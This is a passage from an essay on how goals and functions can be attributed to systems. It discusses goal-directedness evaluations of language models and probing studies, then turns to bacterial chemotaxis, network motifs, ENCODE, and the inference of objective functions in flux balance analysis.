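A researcher could exploit this by choosing the frame that gives the answer she wants. One safeguard is to fix the variables in advance and test how well the resulting description predicts behaviour in new situations. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame, but leave open which way is best. By this standard some frames are better than others, so the choice is not arbitrary, though it still depends on what someone wants to predict. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a score shows only how a system relates to the model we use for it. This seems right, but we can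 still be wrong about that relation, just as we can be wrong about how well a key fits a lock.

### Ability and the use of ability

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two in language models. Let R be a model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the result it would get by fully using its abilities. Its goal-directedness is

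(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices average 15 centimetres, full use of its ability would give 17.5, and it achieves 17, then its score is 0.8. A weak model can score 1 if it uses its full ability. If nothing the system can do beats chance, as with the mouse and the black hole, the formula divides zero by zero.

To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In the tower task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and a model could measure them as often as it liked. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, so averaging 25 measurements of a 10-centimetre block would reduce the error from 1 centimetre to 0.2. They first asked each model to find the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it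 measured every block that accurately.

Another task was to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which mostly takes thought. In a third, the models also had to build the towers while 20% of their actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined all of these. The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and have since been superseded. Each did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

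No model clearly made full use of its abilities in the tower task or the combined one, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and got 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 centimetres for the three tallest. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built its towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

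Ability alone did not determine success in the larger task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to specification, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in many domains before drawing firm conclusions.

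This score compares a system's performance with its own ability, a standard it can fail to meet, so the score partly satisfies the second requirement, that malfunction should be possible. But the score covers only the goal given in the instructions, not any other goals a model has. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught the models to keep their answers short. A model that measures each block only once may then be pursuing brevity very effectively.

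A system might also fall short because it is mistaken about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a full text map of each grid and had it move to a goal one step at a time. On grids 7 squares wide, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

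They also put a key in some grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model reached the goal every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In terms of the causal test, its tendency to move towards keys did not fully adapt when keys no longer had useful consequences.

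They then trained probes on the model's activations to reconstruct its internal map of the grid. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and tended to place the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction reflects the model's internal map, many of its errors came from an inaccurate map rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

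That conclusion calls for caution because two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some of the model's wrong moves would be optimal on a wrong map by chance. Across grid sizes, the model's moves were also optimal more often on the real grid (87%) than on the reconstructed one (83%). Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square, and the match improved when they allowed several candidates. When they altered the activations to change the represented position of the goal or the model, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. The probes therefore show that the activations contain information about the grid, which answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection. They don't show that the model uses this information in the form the probes recover, or that it wants to reach the square it represents as the goal.

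### Goals in simulations of many agents

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that researchers stop looking for goals inside single systems and simulate many agents in realistic surroundings. Researchers could then observe whether behaviour persists, follows norms or changes the environment, without first specifying any agent's goals. The proposal draws partly on an experiment by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, which suggests that mice represent their progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself. Simulating AI systems would also let researchers observe dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone to it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a simulation may soon stop resembling the world, because people's use of these systems keeps changing.

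In an agent-based model, the modeller has to specify the agents, what each can observe and do, how it chooses, and how the surroundings respond. In the economist Thomas Schelling's example, households of two groups live on a grid, and a household moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours belong to its own group. The groups usually end up far more separated than any household requires. The model explains the separation without assuming that anyone aimed at it, but the modeller still has to supply the households' preference about their neighbours.

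The modeller can instead let the households' rules evolve, but must then specify which rules spread, as evolutionary game theory does with payoffs. If the agents are language models, nobody has to write their rules, but they have habits from training, such as an attraction to keys.

We would also need a way to recognise a goal that had emerged. If somebody shuffles Schelling's households, they separate again, so the city recovers from disturbances much as a goal-directed system would. But by Kenton and colleagues' test, separation is not a goal of the households or the city, because the households would follow the same rule even if moving no longer separated the groups.

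## Functions of circuits in living cells

Schelling made up the rule that his households follow. Biologists can measure many of the rules inside a cell and then change the parts, so cells offer a better test of how much a model can reveal about function. Systems biologists usually model a network of molecules with equations of the form

dx/dt = N v(x)

where x lists the concentrations, v lists the reaction rates, and N, like the matrix S in chemical organisation theory, records what each reaction makes and uses up. According to *Understanding biochemical design principles with ensembles of canonical non-linear models* (Bromig, Kremling and Marin-Sanguino, 2020), biologists can read most of N from the genome, but the constants in v are hard to measure, and test-tube values say little about living cells.

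Westerhoff, Brooks and colleagues (2014), in *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, adopt a list of four senses in which biologists use "function". CheR, an enzyme that helps the bacterium *E. coli* steer, can illustrate them:

- Its *activity* is attaching methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, to receptors.
- Its *role* is resetting the receptors so that the bacterium can go on sensing changes.
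- Its *advantage* is whatever a bacterium gains over one that has to steer without it.
- Its *selected effect* is what earlier copies of the enzyme did that helped to spread the gene.

A test-tube experiment can establish the activity but none of the others. Westerhoff and colleagues also distinguish mechanistic explanations, which describe how a circuit works, from design explanations, which compare the circuit with conceivable alternatives to explain why the organism has this one.

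### How a bacterium resets its receptors

*E. coli* swims straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off in a random direction. It compares concentrations over time because it is too small to compare them at its two ends. While the concentration of an attractant such as food is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, which prolongs runs toward higher concentrations. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling frequency returns to its old value within minutes. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that this *exact adaptation* lets the bacterium sense changes across five orders of magnitude of concentration. Without it, a bacterium in surroundings rich in attractant would hardly tumble and could not respond to a further rise.

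Active receptors cause tumbling by way of a messenger protein. Attractant makes receptors less active almost at once, and methyl groups slowly make them more active again. CheR adds these groups, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Some earlier models achieved exact adaptation only because the modellers had carefully matched the rate constants. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, looked for a circuit that would adapt without such matching. In their simplest version, only methylated receptors can be active, CheR always works at its maximum rate V_R, and CheB acts only on active receptors. If M is the number of methylated receptors and A is the number of active ones, then

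dM/dt = V_R − V_B · A/(K + A)

where V_B is CheB's maximum rate and K is the value of A at which CheB reaches half that rate. Provided that V_B is larger than V_R, M stops changing only when

A = K · V_R/(V_B − V_R)

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula.

If receptors are counted in thousands and V_R is 1, V_B is 3 and K is 2, the resting value of A is 1. If half of the methylated receptors are active, M is 2. When attractant reduces the active share to a quarter, A drops to 0.5, so CheB removes methyl groups at a rate of only 0.6 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. M grows until it reaches 4, and A is back at 1. If CheB acted equally on all methylated receptors, M would stay at 2 and A would stay at 0.5.

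Barkai and Leibler tested a more detailed model by altering its rate constants and enzyme levels in thousands of ways. When they randomly doubled or halved every parameter, more than 80% of the altered models still came within 15% of exact adaptation. But the time the models took to adapt varied widely, and resting activity can too, because it depends on the amounts of the enzymes. A cell has only about 200 molecules of CheR, so chance differences in this number could explain why genetically identical bacteria differ in adaptation time and resting activity even though they all adapt.

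Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this in living bacteria by controlling how much CheR the cells made. In the experimental data digitised by Biocircuits, CheR ranges from 0.4 to 5.7 times its normal level. As CheR increases over that range, the adaptation time falls from 22 minutes to 1 minute, and the resting tumbling frequency rises from 0.19 to 0.65 per second. The precision of adaptation, which is 1 when the tumbling frequency returns exactly to its resting level, stays between 0.82 and 1.16 and shows no clear trend.

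Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised the model as an integral controller. Near the resting activity A*, the equation for M is approximately

dM/dt = −g(A − A*)

with g equal to 2/3 in the numerical example. The number of methylated receptors is therefore a running total of past errors, like the heater's output under an integral thermostat. Yi and colleagues argue that adaptation this reliable requires integral control in some form. The materials can vary, however. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* (2018) describes the usual recipe, in which the output controls how fast the cell makes some molecule, while a saturated enzyme breaks that molecule down at a constant rate.

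### What the chemotaxis model takes for granted

The model adds a good deal to the statement that the circuit is "for" adaptation. It explains how imprecise parts can produce a precise return to the resting activity, and it correctly predicted which properties would vary with the level of CheR and which would not. The resting activity also follows from the properties of the enzymes, so nobody has to enter it as a target. This doesn't show that it is a goal, however, because the 500 rabbits on the fox island also arise without being entered as a target, and they are not anyone's goal.

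The equations also don't determine what the circuit is for. While attractant keeps rising, methylation lags behind, so the activity stays below its resting value, and a faster rise keeps it further below. An integral thermostat lags in the same way when the weather warms steadily, which we call a failure, but the bacterium uses the lag to steer. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (2006) suggests that one can view exact adaptation as a consequence of reliably sensing change over time, in which case the exact return to resting activity could be a by-product. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* (2012) argues more generally that adaptations are indispensable but are not the objective, which is to maintain biological functions in changing surroundings. The equation for M also omits the motor, although steering depends on how the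 receptors' output controls it, as Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

We also can't learn from the equations how exact the return has to be. In *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, Mello and Tu find six conditions for perfect adaptation in a fuller model, and they doubt that CheR always works at its maximum rate. Even when some of the conditions fail, the model can adapt almost perfectly. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in nature and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough. To decide when a bacterium's adaptation is defective, we would need to know how much imprecision harms the bacterium. The model correctly describes even the bacteria without CheR,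 which never tumbled, since A settles at 0 if V_R is 0.

### Wiring patterns that recur

In 2002 Uri Alon's group looked for patterns in the network of genes that regulate one another in *E. coli*. Their map had 424 nodes, each a gene or a group of genes that the cell switches on together, and 519 arrows from regulators to the genes they control. In a *feed-forward loop*, X regulates Y, and both X and Y regulate Z. The real network had 40 of these loops. If the arrows were placed at random, the expected number would be about (519/424)³, or 1.8. For a fairer comparison, the group shuffled the arrows but preserved how many enter and leave each node, which gave about 7 loops. They used the term *network motifs* for patterns that are much more common in the real network than in the shuffled ones.

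A network can contain more loops than its shuffled versions even if selection did not favour loops. In 2004 Yael Artzy-Randrup and her colleagues pointed out that this can happen simply because nodes connect mostly to near neighbours, a tendency that the shuffled networks lack.

A feed-forward loop can act as a filter. Suppose that X switches on Y and that Z needs both. When a signal activates X, the amount of Y rises as

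Y(t) = Y_max (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ is the average lifetime of a molecule of Y. If Z needs half of Y_max, it starts after a delay of τ ln 2, which is one half-life of Y. With a half-life of 20 minutes, a 10-minute pulse has no effect on Z. When a longer signal ends, Z's production stops immediately because X is no longer active.

Shmoolik Mangan, Alon Zaslaver and Uri Alon observed this in 2003 in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. The genes responded about 20 minutes late when the signal began but without delay when it ended. The genes for digesting lactose, which lack the loop, showed no such delay at the start.

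### One pattern, many behaviours

If the arrows stay the same but either X or Y is enough to switch on Z, then Z starts at once and continues after the signal stops, until Y falls below its threshold. In 2005 Alon's group found such a loop among the genes that build the bacterium's flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it. The loop kept those genes active for about an hour after their main regulator had switched off.

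Another common motif, the *bifan*, has two inputs and two outputs, and each input affects both outputs. Voit, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *What's next for computational systems biology?*, illustrate it with one output that needs both inputs and another that needs only one. If each input is either on or off, there are 16 possible rules for an output, and 10 of them depend on both inputs. The same bifan can therefore follow any of 100 pairs of rules, even before we consider timing. Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark simulated bifans with continuously varying concentrations in 2006 and found no characteristic behaviour. In 2002, Călin Guet and his colleagues built a library of small circuits in *E. coli* from three regulatory genes and five kinds of control region, which allow 125 combinations. Some circuits with the same connections followed different logical rules.

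Different patterns can also produce the same behaviour. A computer search published in 2009 covered all 16,038 ways of connecting three enzymes that link an input to an output, and 395 of them could adapt reliably. Every one of the 395 contained either a suitable negative feedback loop or an *incoherent* feed-forward loop, in which X affects Z in opposite ways by the two routes. For example, let X stimulate the production of Z while Y reduces it:

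dY/dt = X − Y

dZ/dt = X/Y − Z

If X doubles from 1 to 2, Z rises at first, then returns to 1 as Y climbs to 2. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* (2013) mentions such loops as an alternative to integral feedback, but the two mechanisms respond differently if Z starts to decay twice as fast. This loop leaves Z at 0.5, whereas integral feedback from Z would restore it to 1. An observer who varies only X might never discover the difference.

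### Behaviour and role

Two genes that repress each other can settle with either one on and stay that way after the signal that set them ends. An engineer would call this circuit a memory. It might keep a developing cell committed to the tissue type it has started to form, or keep a tumour cell dividing after the signal to divide has gone. "Memory" fits both cases, so it describes what the circuit does in isolation, not its role in the organism. The same is true of "switch" and "filter". mrcbarbier extends his complaint about existing mathematics to systems biology. He accepts that some simulations show how a requirement on the whole constrains the parts, but says nobody has built a theory on them.

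Research on *design principles*, which compares different ways of doing a given task, offers a partial reply. Voit and colleagues consider a chain of reactions that has to respond to changing demand for its final product. In most realistic conditions, the best arrangement is for the product to inhibit the start of the chain, and this is very common in nature. In another example, a cell sometimes needs more of a substance and can either make it faster or break it down more slowly. If the cell makes it at rate p and breaks down a fraction k of it per hour, the amount settles at p/k. Doubling p and halving k both double the amount, but halving k uses half as much material as doubling p and takes twice as long. Voit and colleagues conclude that criteria outside the pathway determine which is better.

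Bromig and colleagues apply the approach to many models at once. They generate models with different parameters, score them on criteria such as cost and responsiveness, and look for features the successful ones share.

A design principle can also show when a filter would be useful. Suppose a bacterium loses 10 units of growth when it responds to a short pulse of sugar, because it makes enzymes that it never uses, and 20 units when it responds late to a long pulse. The filter then helps only if short pulses are more than twice as common as long ones. Erez Dekel, Shmoolik Mangan and Uri Alon worked out conditions of this kind for the feed-forward loop in 2005.

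These calculations do what mrcbarbier asks, since they derive a requirement on the part from a requirement on the whole. They also address a circuit's advantage as well as its activity, and advantage is the third sense on Westerhoff and colleagues' list. But the researcher supplies the criteria. Voit and colleagues justify looking for good designs by arguing that evolution would probably have removed a design if a better one had been available. This is a reason to expect good designs, but a particular circuit may still have spread by chance or as a side effect of something else, so its advantage today may not be its selected effect.

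### How much of the human genome is functional?

In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, an international project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, announced that it could assign biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. Many biologists had thought that most of the genome was "junk". ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, in at least one type of cell, it encoded a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or had a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein bound to it.

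Dan Graur and his colleagues replied in 2013 that this confuses what DNA does with what selection has preserved it for. Comparisons between species suggest that selection maintains the sequence of only about a tenth of the genome. Graur also argued that people could not survive the mutations if 80% of the genome were functional. A child has about 70 new mutations. Suppose that a fifth of those in functional DNA are harmful. Each child then has about 11 new harmful mutations if 80% of the genome is functional, and about 1.4 if 10% is. In the simplest models of selection, a population with 11 per child needs about 60,000 (e¹¹) times as many births to stay stable as it would without harmful mutations. With 1.4 per child, it needs about 4 (e^1.4) times as many. Selection may be more efficient than these models assume, because one death can remove many harmful mutations at once. The argument also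 does not apply to DNA that matters only for its length or bulk, since changing a letter there does no harm.

Some defenders of ENCODE appealed to Cummins's causal roles instead of selection. But a part has a causal role only if it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, and a protein's binding to a piece of DNA may not contribute to any. ENCODE's definition is closer to equating function with activity. As a test, the biologist Sean Eddy proposed putting a million letters of random DNA into a human cell and looking for the signatures ENCODE used. He expected to find many, because regulatory proteins recognise short sequences that often occur by chance.

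In 2014 members of the consortium acknowledged that much more of the genome is biochemically active than selection has conserved. They recommended combining biochemical evidence with comparisons between species and with experiments that test the effects of altering the DNA.

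## Objective functions in models of metabolism

*Flux balance analysis* predicts the rates of a cell's reactions without the rate constants, which are hard to measure. It assumes that the cell runs its reactions in whatever way maximises some quantity, usually growth. The modeller therefore has to choose this quantity before the model can predict anything.

### One network, three answers

The method starts from the same kind of table S as chemical organisation theory, with a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. For example, a cell might have a single food and two ways of turning it into building material. Route R yields 1 unit of material from each unit of food, and route F yields half a unit.

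| | Uptake | Route R | Route F | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food in the cell | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Building material | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |

Biologists call the reaction rates *fluxes*. Chemical organisation theory requires that no substance run down, whereas flux balance analysis requires every amount to stay constant. In this cell, the two routes must together use exactly as much food as comes in, and growth must equal R + 0.5F. Many combinations of fluxes meet these conditions, so the modeller adds limits on the fluxes and an objective function. *FBApro* (2026) writes the whole problem as

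maximise c · v, subject to Sv = 0 and lb ≤ v ≤ ub

Here v lists the fluxes, lb and ub are their lowest and highest allowed values, and c gives each flux a weight in the objective. Most modellers give growth a weight of 1 and everything else 0. In realistic models, growth is a reaction that uses up amino acids, fats, nucleic acids and other materials in fixed proportions. These proportions come from measurements of what the cell is made of (Zhao, Stettner and colleagues, 2016, *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*).

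If the cell can take in at most 10 units of food an hour, it grows fastest by sending all of it through R, and its growth is 10. Now suppose that it also has an enzyme budget of 10, and that each unit of flux costs 2 in route R and 0.5 in route F:

2R + 0.5F ≤ 10

Route R can then process only 5 units of food by itself. The cell grows fastest with R at 3.33 and F at 6.67, which uses all the food and enzymes and gives a growth of 6.67.

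The answer is R alone if the objective is growth per unit of food, and F alone if it is growth per unit of enzyme. Growth is at most 5 in both cases. The three objectives give different answers, although the network's reactions and limits are the same. *What do cells actually want?* (Feist and Palsson, 2016) makes a similar distinction between the constraints, which express physics and chemistry, and the objective, which is "the biologist's function" and represents what selection has favoured over many generations.

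Standard models do not limit the total amount of enzyme in a cell. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* points out that growth is the uptake rate multiplied by the yield (growth per unit of food), so maximising growth at a fixed uptake rate means maximising yield. These models predict growth well when microbes use food efficiently, and badly when microbes turn much of it into waste products. For example, the bacterium *Lactobacillus plantarum* reaches the predicted growth on glycerol, a poor food, once it has adapted. On glucose, it produces lactate and has a lower yield than the model predicts.

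### Evolving bacteria towards a predicted optimum

In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson tested a growth-maximising model on *E. coli*, which at first grew more slowly on glycerol than the model predicted. The researchers repeatedly moved some of the bacteria to fresh medium, so that the fastest-growing descendants took over. After 40 days, or about 700 generations, the bacteria reached the predicted growth rate, and repeat runs gave the same result.

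This is good evidence for the model because the prediction came first and the original bacteria did not fit it. However, the transfers selected for fast growth, and Feist and Palsson accept that objectives imposed by such experiments are "man-made". The experiment shows that selection for growth can bring *E. coli* to the optimum of a model that maximises growth, but not what selection favoured in its normal surroundings.

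In a longer experiment, Richard Lenski's group has kept populations of *E. coli* growing on glucose since 1988. In 2013 William Harcombe and his colleagues examined strains from it that had evolved for 50,000 generations. According to Zhao and colleagues, the strains had moved away from the efficiency that the growth-maximising model predicts. Harcombe's group concluded that the model predicts evolution better when the ancestor starts further from the optimum.

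Erez Dekel and Uri Alon studied the enzyme *E. coli* uses to split lactose. Making the enzyme slows growth, while using it speeds growth by an amount that depends on how much lactose there is. They measured these two parts of the objective function separately, then calculated the amount of enzyme that maximizes growth at each lactose concentration. In a simple case, if an amount z of enzyme slows growth by z² and speeds it by Lz, where L is the amount of lactose, growth is fastest when z is L/2. Dekel and Alon then let bacteria evolve at different lactose concentrations. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* reports that the cells reached the predicted enzyme levels within a few hundred generations. Because Dekel and Alon had measured both effects beforehand, they had little room to adjust the objective function afterwards.

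Growth is a less reliable objective when cells share what they make. The bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* releases an enzyme that breaks milk protein into usable pieces, some of which drift to neighbouring cells. A cell that makes no enzyme saves the resources needed to produce it and still gets food, so non-producers spread and the enzyme can disappear from the population. As in the hawk-dove game, selection does not always lead to what is best for the group.

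### Comparing objectives with measured fluxes

Researchers can estimate the fluxes in a cell by feeding it sugar that contains heavy carbon atoms and tracing where the atoms end up. *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli* (Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer, 2007) compared such measurements with the predictions of 11 objectives, combined with eight adjustable constraints, in six conditions. No single objective fitted all six conditions. When glucose was plentiful and the bacteria could respire oxygen or nitrate, the most accurate predictions came from maximizing the yield of ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy, per unit of flux. When nutrients were scarce, they came from maximizing the total yield of ATP or of biomass.

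Schuetz and colleagues think these objectives partly reflect how selection has shaped the regulation of metabolism. But even with only one constraint at a time, 11 objectives and eight constraints give 88 combinations, so some may fit a given condition by luck. Objectives can also differ in how they weight their terms. *Identification of Metabolic Engineering Targets through Analysis of Optimal and Sub-Optimal Routes* gives ATP 20 times the weight of biomass in *E. coli*, because ATP production had been found to explain the fluxes in several mutants. The paper reports that its results do not depend on the exact weight, which is reassuring for engineers but means the results can't be used to check whether 20 is right.

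A cell that seems to change its objective may have the same objective throughout and face a limit that the model leaves out. With the enzyme budget, the imaginary cell always maximises growth, but it uses R alone when it can take in at most 5 units of food and puts 4 units through each route when it can take in 8. In 2009 Douwe Molenaar and his colleagues used a more detailed model, in which a cell divides its resources between ribosomes, transporters and metabolic enzymes. They showed that maximising growth could explain why cells shift from efficient to wasteful metabolism.

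Another way to deal with several objectives is to keep them all. A state is *Pareto-optimal* if no other possible state does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Suppose the imaginary cell's objectives are growth and yield. R alone can give a growth of 5 and a yield of 1, and the equal mix gives 6 and 0.75, so neither is better on both. F alone gives a growth of 5 and a yield of 0.5. It is not Pareto-optimal, because R alone can grow as fast on half the food.

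Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues, in *Multidimensional optimality of microbial metabolism* (2012), studied the measured fluxes of nine bacteria. The bacteria were close to, but not on, the surface of states that are Pareto-optimal for three objectives: high ATP yield, high biomass yield and low total flux, a proxy for needing little enzyme. They explain the gap by a further trade-off between doing well in present conditions and needing little adjustment when conditions change. The University of Groningen (2012) described this as a compromise that keeps bacteria flexible in their use of nutrients.

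The claim that bacteria are near this surface can be false, as the example of F alone shows, but it is weaker than the claim that they maximise growth, because many different states are on the surface. The appeal to flexibility should be tested separately. If it is right, bacteria that evolve for a long time in constant conditions should move closer to the surface and adjust less easily to a new food.

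### Inferring the objective

Suppose that a biologist measures R at 3.33 and F at 6.67 in the imaginary cell and knows both limits. Any objective of the form aR + bF, with positive weights, would predict these fluxes if a is between 1 and 4 times b. Growth is one such objective, with a equal to 2b. The objective is total uptake when a equals b and total enzyme use when a equals 4b, though in these two cases some other fluxes do equally well. Even perfect measurements are therefore consistent with a range of objectives, as they were with a range of rewards for the rat in its cage.

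In 2003, *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* introduced ObjFind, a program that looks for the weights that best explain a set of measured fluxes. ObjFind may stop at weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. Zhao and colleagues' invFBA avoids this problem by using linear programming, the same kind of calculation as flux balance analysis, to find all the weights that fit about equally well. It then usually selects a simple set.

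They first applied invFBA to simulated *E. coli* that maximised growth on glucose, succinate or glycerol. It recovered growth as the objective each time. On succinate, however, maximising succinate uptake fitted just as well, because a cell short of succinate has to take up all it can to grow. When they added errors to the simulated fluxes, the method stopped recovering growth at an error between 1% and 10%.

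Zhao and colleagues also used fluxes estimated from gene activity in the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis*. The simplest objective was growth at every time point, but objectives with a large weight on releasing pyruvate were also consistent with the data. They warn that the bacteria may release pyruvate only because they take in food faster than they can process it. An inferred objective can therefore include a side effect, which an account of function should exclude under the first requirement.

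For Lenski's strains, invFBA found infinitely many possible objectives, but growth alone was not among them for the ancestor or for any evolved strain. This is surprising because Lenski's procedure mostly selects for fast growth. Measurement error may explain it, since small errors had already hidden growth in the simulated cells. The method did separate the strains that released little acetate from the others, and its results suggested that the objectives of these strains put more weight on respiration. Zhao and colleagues found that this difference was robust to experimental error. They also caution against reading weights as degrees of importance, because the weights depend on the typical sizes of the fluxes, which in their units are about 1 for growth and often about 20 for glucose uptake.

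### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods fit the measurements more closely, but a close fit may be weak evidence about the objective. Wen, Papoutsakis and Ierapetritou (2025), in *Optimization-based framework with flux balance analysis (FBA) and metabolic pathway analysis (MPA)*, worry that ObjFind may fit one set of conditions too closely. Their method, TIObjFind, weights the pathways that link a food to a product, rather than weighting every reaction.

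TIObjFind was tested on two fermentations by *Clostridium acetobutylicum*, a bacterium that makes solvents. In the first, the bacteria made 28.90 units of butanol for every 100 of glucose, and the calculation with TIObjFind's weights gave the same amount. But the weights came from measurements of that same fermentation, and a calculation without weights gave 28.55. In the second fermentation, the bacteria made no acetone, but the calculation gave 3.32 units with TIObjFind's weights and 2.14 without them. The table of reactions and the measured amounts therefore account for most of the fit.

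Monteiro, Morrissey and Kontoravdi (2026), in *CellTarget*, reach a similar conclusion for hamster ovary cells, which drug companies use to make antibodies. Their program repeatedly adjusts the weights in the objective to bring the predicted fluxes closer to the measured ones. They studied cells that made an antibody and cells that did not, in growing and stationary phases. They also varied the number of candidate objectives, from about six reactions to every reaction in the model.

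The predicted fluxes matched the measurements well in every case, and adding more candidates made little difference. The inferred objectives were much less stable. Using the same data from growing cells that made the antibody, a model with 144 reactions gave high weights to growth, antibody production and glutamine uptake, while a much larger model gave a high weight only to glutamine uptake. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the constraints matter more than the objective, which they call a modelling assumption. They based the flux limits on experimental measurements, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

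Growth is an especially doubtful objective for cells in an animal's body. Lin, Khattar and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs*, point out that the brain, muscles and liver use half of the body's oxygen although most of their cells are not dividing. Their review describes the SCOOTI method, which infers objectives from data such as gene activity when researchers lack measured fluxes. It calculates the fluxes that would maximise each substance, then finds the combination that best matches the cell. The method can distinguish dividing cells from resting ones, so the inferred objectives carry information about a cell's state. However, a muscle cell's contribution to movement is not a quantity in its own network.

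### Enzymes at the right time

Flux balance analysis assumes that nothing accumulates, so it cannot be used to find the order in which a cell should switch on its enzymes when its food changes. *Optimal control* can be used to find this order. The modeller gives a rule for how the amounts x change, dx/dt = f(x, u), where u(t) is the amount of each enzyme at time t, and looks for the schedule u(t) that minimizes some total penalty.

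Suppose a cell converts a batch of food into a product in two steps and has 1 unit of enzyme to divide between them. Each step's hourly rate equals its enzyme multiplied by the amount waiting for that step. With half of the enzyme on each step throughout, a molecule takes 4 hours on average. If the cell instead puts all its enzyme into the first step for an hour and then moves 62% of it to the second, the average falls to about 3.6 hours, because the second enzyme has nothing to work on at the start and making it early is a waste.

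Edda Klipp and her colleagues predicted such waves of enzymes in 2002. *Using optimal control to understand complex metabolic pathways* (Tsiantis and Banga, 2020) describes how the group assumed a limit on total enzyme and predicted the order of activation without knowing how cells regulate their genes. Alon Zaslaver, Uri Alon and their colleagues later measured the activity of the genes that *E. coli* uses to make amino acids, and found that the genes switched on in the predicted order, a pattern they called "just-in-time".

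The experiment supports the prediction but only weakly supports any particular objective, because any objective that penalises both delay and unused enzyme would probably give the same order. Tsiantis and Banga warn that even small problems of this kind can have hundreds of schedules that are better than all similar ones but not the best overall. A prediction may therefore fail simply because the program missed the best schedule. They have proposed inferring the objective from measurements over time, but that requires a model with rate constants, which flux balance analysis was meant to avoid.

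### Can an objective always be made to fit?

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin published a famous attack on explanations of this kind, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Putting a dome on round arches always creates them, so the spandrels in St Mark's in Venice are a by-product of the design, even though their mosaics fit so well that the spaces seem made for them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an organism into traits and invent a use for each. If one proposed use proves wrong, they try another, and if a trait seems imperfect, they say it is the best compromise between several uses. Biologists who work this way may never consider that a trait is a by-product, an accident or a result of how bodies develop.

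Researchers modelling metabolism have changed the objective between conditions, chosen the weights on different objectives because they fit the data, and added flexibility as a further objective when bacteria were not quite optimal by the original one. They can also add constraints, such as a limit on the cell's total enzyme. This limit explains why a cell uses a wasteful route to break down food alongside an efficient one, but a modeller who could freely choose how much enzyme each route needs could explain almost any mixture of the two.

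Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1994 that we can test optimality models. They separated the claim that selection has influenced a trait from the much stronger claim that selection alone is enough to predict it. To test the stronger claim, one builds a model that includes only selection and checks whether its numerical predictions are accurate. One also has to check individuals, since a population's average may be optimal when many of its members are not. Whether adaptationism is right in general then depends on how many traits pass these tests. Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that this procedure is biased in favour of adaptationism.

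We can reduce the bias by testing a model without any objective against the same measurements. *Flux sampling* provides such a model by drawing fluxes at random from all the combinations that the constraints allow. In the imaginary cell, only 4% of these combinations reach 90% of the highest possible growth, so if a real cell grew that fast, chance would be a poor explanation. If the constraints are so tight that nearly every allowed combination resembles the measurements, as may have happened with the hamster cells, a good fit is no evidence for any objective.

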